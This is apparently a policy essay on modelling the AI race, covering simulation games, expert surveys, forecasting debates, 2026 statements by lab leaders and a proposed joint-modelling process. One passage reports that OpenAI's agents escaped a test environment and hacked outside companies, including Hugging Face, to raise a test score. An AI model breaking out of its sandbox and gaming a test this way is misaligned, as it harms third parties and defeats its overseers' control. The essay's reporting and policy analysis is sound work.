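Several groups have tried to model the AI race, act it out in a game or estimate how dangerous it is. The participants were mostly researchers, students and forecasters. A few exercises included people from AI companies or governments, but representatives of competing companies or states did not build a model together in any of these exercises.

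### A model of a pause

In 2026 a small team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, built a system dynamics model of how regulation might slow or stop AI development. No companies or governments took part. The team designed the model for activists and policymakers, who can change its settings and see the effects.

The team's first attempts in simulation software produced detailed pieces that didn't fit together, so the members wrote short causal stories in plain English. Some members checked these stories against published research while others drew the stories as maps. The team then turned the best map into stocks and flows. The steps came in much the same order as in Gloucester, but the team had no clients to question the stories.

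The model has three layers. The bottom one, Reality, contains the technology and the market. These affect Perception, which covers the harm AI is doing now and the harm people expect from it. Perception affects Response, where lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation, and regulation in turn limits development in the bottom layer. The main loops are these:

- Progress in AI brings better tools and more investment, which speed up further progress.
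- More capable AI helps safety researchers, but it also gives them more powerful systems to control.
- Harm angers the public, and public anger leads to rules that limit progress.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

These loops don't include the one in which two rivals each speed up because the other has. Strategic competition appears mainly as a political argument that can crowd out safety. The model is therefore more about whether society can restrain AI developers than about whether developers can restrain one another.

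The clearest result came from a miniature version with only a growing capability and the limits that chase it. Two equations reproduce the pattern:

*change in capability per year = a × (capability − limits)*

*change in limits per year = b × (capability − limits)*

The gap between capability and limits then grows at a rate of *a* − *b*. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gap keeps widening and capability grows exponentially. If *a* and *b* are equal, capability grows in a straight line. Capability levels off only if *b* is larger, meaning society turns the gap into new limits faster than capability accelerates.

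Capability may still level off too high to be safe, though. Suppose capability starts at 10, limits start at 0 and *a* is 20%. Capability then stops at 30 if *b* is 30%, but at 210 if *b* is 21%, which could be far beyond the point of danger. The result also depends on limits growing smoothly with the gap, but real limits jump when governments pass laws, and governments sometimes repeal them.

In the full model, a harmful incident leads to a new rule only after many steps, each with some delay and some loss of pressure. The team concludes that modest-looking transparency laws could matter a lot if they help governments respond faster. Such conclusions are still hypotheses, because the team hasn't yet done a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the model's settings to see whether they hold up. It cites a lack of time and suitable tools.

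In the team's experience, putting numbers on vague ideas made members spell out assumptions they had never examined, and their list of open questions grew as they worked. The team reports this in reply to a common objection to models like this one, that the numbers make vague ideas look settled. It also argues that the objection mistakes the model for a summary of what everybody knows.

This is a good answer for the people who build a model, but it is less reassuring about those who use it. Even the Gloucester clients, who had helped with their model, began treating its numbers as the truth. The team's method would also be hard for rivals to copy. When a result seemed implausible, the members took this as a sign of faulty logic and looked for the mistake. An AI executive and an activist would find different results implausible, and might each "correct" the model in a different direction.

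### A map of the arguments

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an earlier attempt to map the debate about AI risk instead of the race. The project aimed to show the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and how they are related. It built on a diagram that researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn a few years before. The team were researchers from a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and several research groups, some working as volunteers. They reviewed the literature and consulted other experts, but they made the map for other researchers.

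The map led from inputs, such as progress in computer hardware, through disputed questions about how advanced AI would develop, to possible catastrophes. The team planned to let users enter their own probabilities, so people who disagreed could see how much each disputed point affected the final risk. This would help rivals, because they could map a disagreement without settling it first.

However, an arrow on this map meant only that knowing about one thing should change your estimate of another, not necessarily that one caused the other. The arrows also never formed a loop, so the map could include a race as something that made a catastrophe more likely, but it couldn't show how one developer's speed affects a rival, whose response then affects the first developer. This made the map more useful for finding out why people disagree about AI than for understanding why developers race.

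### Playing the race

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act out the AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which technologies to research, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. A team that deploys the most advanced kind of AI rolls to find out whether that AI is safe.

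Gruetzemacher and colleagues found several patterns that kept coming back:

- When all research was public, the companies almost always raced.
- Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until near the end.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected.
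- No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

Ignorance doesn't easily explain the players' refusal to delay, since in at least 25 of the games most of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. After watching them race, the facilitators concluded that giving companies and governments more information is not enough and that their incentives have to change.

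But some of these patterns were built into the game. It has victory conditions, and players who deploy an unsafe system face no real-world consequences. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and wrote the rules so that companies would get ahead of governments that failed to act early. The three facilitators also helped design the game and analysed the results. They filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory.

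The players weren't rivals either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. The other 38 were played within existing groups. Nineteen of these were courses or student groups and four were groups from AI companies, but the listed categories don't include government. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The facilitators report that teams playing China tended to act consistently and take safety seriously. This shows how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government, and may be weak evidence of how it would behave.

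From conversations during and just after the games, the facilitators got the impression that players had changed their minds, sometimes a lot, about how quickly AI could transform society and what drives other actors. The facilitators themselves came to think that a good outcome often requires the United States and China to agree in advance that whichever develops the most advanced AI first will respect the other's autonomy. This is the sort of new option that a shared model is supposed to reveal. But they could not say what would stop the winner from breaking its promise, and they thought that verifying the promise would take unprecedented cooperation on some of the most sensitive technology that states have.

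Companion modellers would have asked the players to help rewrite the rules. That happened here at least once, when the designers added a way to track computing power at a participant's request.

### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

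The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 to 5. Competitive dynamics tied with two other risks for the highest score, 3.49. This is the risk that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices don't change | With pragmatic safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
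| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't estimates of human extinction. They also shouldn't be added up, because they overlap, since a race could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

The experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut the risk from competition by more than half, a larger proportion than for the other two risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether a large reduction means the experts considered a risk easy to reduce or had more room to lower a high estimate. The second explanation doesn't fit competition very well, because its estimate started lower than the other two and fell by about as much.

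A bigger difficulty is that the experts were told to assume that organisations and governments would make these efforts. A race is worrying mainly because competitors might not, which the study describes as a collective-action problem. The 7% is therefore an estimate of the danger that would remain if much of that problem had already been solved.

The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because its members could nominate themselves and rated only risks in their own area. About 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

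Anonymity in a Delphi study protects participants from pressure to agree with somebody senior, but it also limits what rivals can learn about one another. An employee of one lab might see that most of the panel considered the race dangerous without learning whether anyone at a competing lab did. The study can correct beliefs about the danger, but it creates little of the common knowledge that two labs would need before either was willing to risk slowing down.

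### Eight weeks of disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with an excellent record of prediction, and 11 domain experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

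The institute asked everybody for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. These were the median answers:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The arguments seem to have caused little of even this small convergence. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

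The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for cruxes, the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

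*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, finds that people differ mainly in their causal models, their forecasts and their ideas of intelligence and control, and less in their moral values. A joint map could show these differences accurately without making rivals agree about the danger. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried experts that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. Assumptions this broad are hard to settle by arguing about one causal link on a map.

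Other evidence is somewhat more hopeful. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. But many scientific disputes are narrower than the future of AI, and the collaborators can often run an experiment.

Some sceptics may also not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Experts who knew more of the concepts tended to be more concerned. This could be because the arguments are persuasive, or because people who are already worried read more about them. The institute's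 sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views, which is a reason not to expect much from explanation alone.

Rivals might not need to agree about the probability. In the simple model of a pause described earlier, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side prefers a joint pause once it puts the chance of disaster above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.12% would then race, and someone who puts it at 20% would prefer to pause. If disaster is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1% and both would prefer to pause. The comparison is rough, because the participants were forecasting any such catastrophe by 2100, not the risk from one developer's system. But it fits some sceptics' statement that even a 1% chance would be far too high and would call for a similar response.

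The two sides were also closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in human population or well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%. A workshop might therefore make more progress by asking which precautions each party would accept than by trying to agree on the size of the risk.

The participants had no competing products to protect, so minds would probably be harder to change at AI companies. On the other hand, the project tested only whether argument changes beliefs about a distant catastrophe. It didn't test the other ways a shared model could lead to restraint, because the participants weren't trying to design an agreement or persuade one another that they would slow down.

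Later data hasn't shown which side deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. The paper follows up on an earlier project with 169 participants, not on the collaboration.

### Maps by the people affected

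Most of these exercises left out people who are affected by AI but don't work on it. In community-based system dynamics, by contrast, the people who live inside a system define the problem, identify related issues and choose where to act, according to *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020). The paper cites uses of this practice in maternal and child health, food supply, mental health and alcohol abuse.

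*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes using the method before developers decide what an AI system should do. Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a loan. Its engineers may treat a missed payment as a fact about the borrower. Borrowers might draw a loop in which a refusal forces people to take more expensive credit, which makes them miss payments and leads to more refusals. The engineers could then see that their software would help produce the data that later versions learn from.

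Affected people have built such maps mainly in health and food, and the two AI papers argue for extending the practice to AI. But AI developers seldom give affected people that much control. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people on specific details but did not let them make the main design decisions. Researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money, and some used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithms.

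A bank's engineers and its borrowers have unequal power, but they aren't racing each other as AI labs are. The method could help the public say what it fears from an AI race, but it's not obvious how it would make two labs trust each other.

### Who was missing

| Exercise | Who took part | Involvement of companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp model | A small research team | None |
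| MTAIR map | Researchers and volunteers | None as rivals; experts gave advice |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly students, researchers and people interested in AI risk | Four groups from AI companies, each playing among themselves |
| Delphi study | 272 experts | Individuals from both, answering anonymously |
| Adversarial collaboration | 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts | People took part as forecasters and experts, not as delegates |

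A more recent workshop shows how much technical work remains even for people who don't have to bargain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. They concentrated on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways people could lose control of AI, rather than on competition between developers. The questions they left open included who should build and check the models and how much companies should disclose.

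Those questions are becoming practical. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced AI to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts haven't agreed on any. Companies that follow the code could therefore each build a different model of the same danger, without input from competitors or the public.

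## What companies, governments and critics say drives the AI race

The people who would need to attend a joint modelling workshop on AI have already described much of the race in public. Their statements from the second half of 2026 give only a rough idea of their mental models, because they were also addressing investors, regulators and their own staff. A chief executive who blames competition may believe that explanation, or may just find it a convenient reason not to slow down.

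### From a petition to a delay

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is one of the benefits that a joint model is supposed to bring.

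Calls for government action had increased after several disclosures by AI companies. On 21 July, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a test. One was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, Axios reported.

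On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. Like some of the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration, he attributed the change to events rather than to someone else's argument.

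Amodei's rivals responded quickly. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also lists Google's leadership among those who agreed within 24 hours.

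On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, let an independent outsider assess it, and report to an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

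The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline lets each government explain an accident to the other, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay a pretraining run, the first stage of training a new model, by six weeks. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones.

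### The cost of slowing alone

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a developer is at a disadvantage if it slows down while others continue. Martin, who studies technology and national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

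Some of the companies' critics agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's proposals but agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts much of the case for beating China but accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, is a partial exception. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies that they are the frontier, so they could just agree not to build superintelligence. So in his view, the American labs could end their part of the race whenever they liked.

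Sacks reasons differently about China. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning in June that too much regulation could erase the United States' lead of six to nine months. But a six-month delay would help Chinese developers just as much if the labs chose it as if regulation forced it. If Sacks's two positions are consistent, he must expect the labs to slow down only a little or to judge the risk better than a regulator would.

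Investors add pressure through the loop between progress and investment that the AI Safety Camp team mapped. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the September statements. Even if a lab got a firm promise from its rival, it would still answer to shareholders who had paid for rapid growth. A map that showed only how the labs react to one another would leave out this pressure.

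Altman says a shift towards safety will be expensive but worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that he also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The postponement is better evidence of what he believes than a supportive post, because he could lose something by delaying.

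### Would China overtake?

President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, and Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares the fear that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and rejects a full pause partly for that reason. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He would also keep American export controls.

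People in this debate mean different things by a "lead". Sacks measures it in months. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, measures it in computing power and says democracies are well ahead. Bauschard asks which capabilities count, how far ahead a country has to be and for how long. He also asks why a slight advantage in AI models should bring military dominance, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A modelling group would have to agree on a definition before it could draw arrows from "lead" to its effects.

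Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Whether he is right that little would be lost depends on how much this would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

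If Sacks is right about the lead and China doesn't slow down at all, the first delay would use up a fifth to a third of the lead, and the second would use up two-fifths to five-sixths. These figures depend on forecasts that may be wrong, and the lead may have changed since June.

Lifland also thinks the American lead is short, but he wants the opposite policy from Sacks because he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead could cover. He therefore thinks the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

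None of these claims about China comes from a Chinese official, company or researcher, so the arrow from an American slowdown to China's response is one side's guess about the other. Intelligence Rising had the same weakness, because the people playing the Chinese government were mostly Western.

### What a careful leader does to the others

Amodei has long argued that a company can start a "race to the top" by being both safe and successful. In his November essay, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

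He says this works best for the company in front, but admits "being ahead also accelerates the field". So his causal map would have two arrows from Anthropic's success, one to its rivals' safety and one to their speed. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he doesn't compare the sizes of the two effects.

Altman's quick promise on evaluators is some evidence for the first arrow. Karpf doubts that copying such a practice would achieve much. Bank supervisors have power, he argues, because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An equally skilled evaluator working beside those employees for a fifth of the pay, $80,000, would sooner or later apply for a job there. If he is right, labs could end up copying something that only looks like a safeguard.

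The second arrow also bears on the question of China. If a leader speeds up its followers, for example by showing them what works, then it also slows them down when it slows down itself:

*lead lost = delay × (1 − share of the delay that the follower also suffers)*

If half of an American delay carries over to China, a two-month delay shortens the American lead by one month. Somebody who thinks Anthropic's success has sped up the whole field should worry less about a slowdown than somebody who thinks each country advances independently. Building a joint model would make people state both how far they think progress spreads and how much they think a slowdown would shrink the lead, and notice when those beliefs don't fit together.

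### Rules and the companies that want them

Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on pace. Lifland supports the first three and also thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, though Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, quotes him as saying OpenAI doesn't need to wait for one.

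Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. Karpf writes that Amodei consistently favours regulation that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage, because it already does what the rules would require of everyone. Sacks opposes an approval process for AI. He also opposes the antitrust waiver that Amodei wants for talks between labs, saying the waiver would let them "form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for a waiver a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

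A rule can both reduce danger and favour Anthropic. If mandatory testing catches dangerous models and costs Anthropic's rivals more than it costs Anthropic, Amodei and Karpf are both right, and a diagram could show the two effects as separate arrows from the rule. The support from Altman and Musk is weak evidence against the suspicion that pacing serves only Anthropic, but pacing could still help all the established companies against newcomers.

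Sacks wants less government and Karpf wants more, but both favour making companies pay for the harm they cause. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. Karpf cites Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could do more to hold the industry liable. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. Liability is a balancing loop, because harm leads to costs and costs lead to caution. But the loop starts only after someone has been harmed or a company expects to be sued, and no company can pay out more than it is worth, so liability should work better against ordinary failures than against a disaster.

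### What a six-week delay buys

In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The 14-day wait would achieve more than the pretraining delay. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A likely reason is that the wait would apply to each new model and weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, whereas the pretraining delay happens once and other research continues in the meantime.

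Amodei describes his measures as first steps and doesn't claim that six weeks is enough. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Lifland agrees that extra time is valuable, but he and Amodei differ by years on how much the world needs. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe.

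A joint simulation could be useful because people easily assume that a six-week delay in one stage of the work means six more weeks of safety, much as Moxnes's players misjudged how a reindeer pasture would respond to a smaller herd. The companies would at least learn which restrictions gained the most time for the least sacrifice.

The table sets out where people stand on the disputed links.

| Disputed link | Affirm | Deny or doubt | No stated position |
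|---|---|---|---|
| An American slowdown lets China overtake | Leavy; Sacks, if overregulation causes it; Lifland, if it lasts for years without a deal | Amodei, if it is moderate and coordinated | July signatories, who mention pressure on countries but not China |
| A safety-minded leader pulls others up | Amodei | Karpf, unless governments enforce the practices | July signatories |
| A safety-minded leader speeds everyone up | Amodei, as a cost of being ahead | Nobody listed here | July signatories |
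| New safety rules reduce risk | Amodei; Altman; Lifland | Sacks, who prefers liability to an approval process | July signatories, who want governance tools but name no rules |
| The legal changes that labs want protect incumbents | Karpf; Sacks and Hanley and Rao, on the antitrust waiver | Amodei, who says he supports regulation despite such accusations | July signatories |
| A delay of a few weeks buys useful time | Amodei, as a first step; Lifland, for a repeated 14-day wait | Lifland, for the single pretraining delay | July signatories |

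The July signatories avoided nearly every disputed link, which probably helps explain how 1,171 people from competing companies could sign the same text. A more detailed joint model would be harder to agree on.

### A promise without a number

In the eleven weeks between the September endorsements and Anthropic's delay, Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and Altman said the company now writes explicit safety cases (arguments that a step is safe) before training runs that could greatly increase capability. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with its two main rivals on safety for several weeks.

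The public agreement led to some action, but the companies' joint commitments covered oversight and standards, while each company acted alone on steps that affected speed. On the five-level scale, the accord is a formal decision about safety controls, and some companies have started to implement parts of it. On pace, the companies have reached only agreement in the room. OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent on the day the accord was signed. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

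Misunderstanding doesn't explain this very well, at least among the American labs, whose leaders describe the same loop and have each known since September that the others do too. If mutual doubt had been the only obstacle, as in the stag hunt, the endorsements should have made a common limit much easier to reach. Knowing the risks isn't always enough within a company either. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

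Lack of verification is a more plausible explanation. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. But Sacks and Karpf, who agree on little else, both question the independence of METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei gives as an example. Karpf cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An evaluator that satisfies the company that invited it might still not convince a rival that the company is keeping its word.

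At present, however, evaluators have little to verify, because the labs have endorsed "pacing" without saying how much slower each will go. Evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but not whether it exceeds a limit that nobody has set. Barrett and Dannenberg's students at least pledged a definite number of chips, and most of those who didn't know the threshold still broke their pledges. A promise to pace is even easier to make, because nobody can show that a company has broken it.

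This suggests that incentives are the main obstacle to coordination between the American labs. With a numerical limit, each company and its investors could see what it would have to give up. The labs could already have proposed figures to the government that would take effect only once everyone had accepted them and evaluators were in place. So far, they have jointly committed to much less.

Eleven weeks is a short time, though, and the acid rain negotiators needed years. Fear of the law may also have discouraged the companies, especially after a lawsuit accused them of coordinating a slowdown (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

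Verification matters more between the United States and China, because neither government can expect to put evaluators in the other's laboratories as easily as Anthropic invited them into its own. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He considers an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, harder to reach, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, but it would be harder to verify, because satellites can count missile silos while much of the work of improving an AI system happens inside a company's computers.

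The Toda Peace Institute objects that Amodei's plan relies too heavily on coordination among democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on how to verify limits on frontier AI, starting before the next major leap in capability. It would also give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting testing standards. Those states have no frontier lab to protect, and most of the arguments above leave them out.

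## How a joint model of AI competition could be built and tested

In the field cases, shared models led to action mainly where circumstances already favoured an agreement. The table rates AI competition among the leading American labs and between the United States and China on seven of those circumstances.

| Condition | Among American labs | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Holds | Uncertain |
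| Urgency | Holds | Uncertain |
| A body able to act on the result | Uncertain | Fails |
| Repeated contact | Holds | Uncertain |
| Manageable number of parties | Holds | Holds for now |
| Observable compliance | Uncertain | Fails for limits on pace |
| Tolerable power gaps | Holds | Uncertain |

Labs depend on one another more than the farmers in Bhutan and Thailand did. A farmer at the top of a stream lost nothing if the villages below managed their fields badly, but an accident at a lagging lab could harm the leader too. A leader that slows down also needs the others to hold back. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, Anthropic wants labs to be able to verify that rivals around the world have slowed or stopped, because otherwise the "least cautious" could catch up. But a government that puts the chance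 of disaster near zero won't feel it needs its rival's restraint. There is too little direct evidence from Chinese officials and companies to say how dependent they feel, or how urgent they think the problem is.

The labs disagree about who should act. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules. Congress could set them for the United States, but nobody could impose a common limit on both the United States and China.

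American labs already meet regularly. Most of the large ones belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, describes several weeks of further contact in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The incident hotline is only a start on contact between the two countries.

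The number of parties is manageable, since six companies signed the White House accord and only a few Chinese developers would need to join them. The power gap between the leading labs also looks tolerable, but the gap between any of them and the public is much wider and probably resembles the one between the park chief and the villagers in Nan.

Compliance with an agreed test is easier to check than compliance with a limit on the pace of AI development, especially between the two countries, so a first project should aim at a decision about testing rather than pace.

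### A process for sixteen people

The process described here is an original proposal. It borrows from the field cases, and nobody has tried it on AI competition.

**The group should name the decision its model is meant to inform** before it draws anything. One suitable decision is how dangerous a model's capabilities must be to trigger a pause under the scheme Alaga and Schuett describe in *Coordinated pausing*. In that scheme, evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. The other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work too, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous is "sufficiently",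 and call this one of the most difficult parts of the scheme.

The group would recommend what result should trigger a pause, which work should stop and what should allow it to resume. It would send the recommendation to the companies that signed the accord, the participating Chinese developers and both governments. Each recipient would promise beforehand to reply in writing within 60 days.

**The convener.** An institute with money from both countries and none from AI companies should run the process, much as an East-West institute built RAINS. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because all six members that Felstead lists are American companies. The convener would also control the model, so a party that objected to a causal link could add its own version but could not stop the work, as any government could with the joint studies on the Nile.

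Of the 16 seats, three American and three Chinese labs would have one each, and the American and Chinese governments would have two each. The other six would go to two officials from countries without a leading lab and four people from civil society bodies such as consumer groups, trade unions and safety organisations. Under Maryland's 75% rule, five votes could block an option, so the American members, the Chinese members or the other six could each do so by voting together, but no single company could.

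The 12 participants at Mae Salaep couldn't pass on what they had learned just by describing it, so each delegate would bring a superior to the opening and closing meetings and repeat the exercise with colleagues at their own organization. If China declined to take part, a separate group in China could map the same decision, and the convener could compare the two maps. Asking Americans to guess China's views instead would repeat a weakness of Intelligence Rising.

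For two months before the first joint meeting, the civil society members and the countries without a lab would prepare separately with their own modeller, and the convener would pay for their time. They would decide what they need from an agreement. They would also work out what they can offer or withhold, such as access to markets or sites for data centres, so that they don't end up like the poorer farmers at Mae Salaep.

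**The first map.** About 15 variables should fit on one page:

- *Competition:* each developer's pace, computing power, investment, perceived lead, and how quickly methods spread to followers.
- *Safety:* model capability, safety research, testing before release, accidents and near misses, and the expected damage from a disaster.
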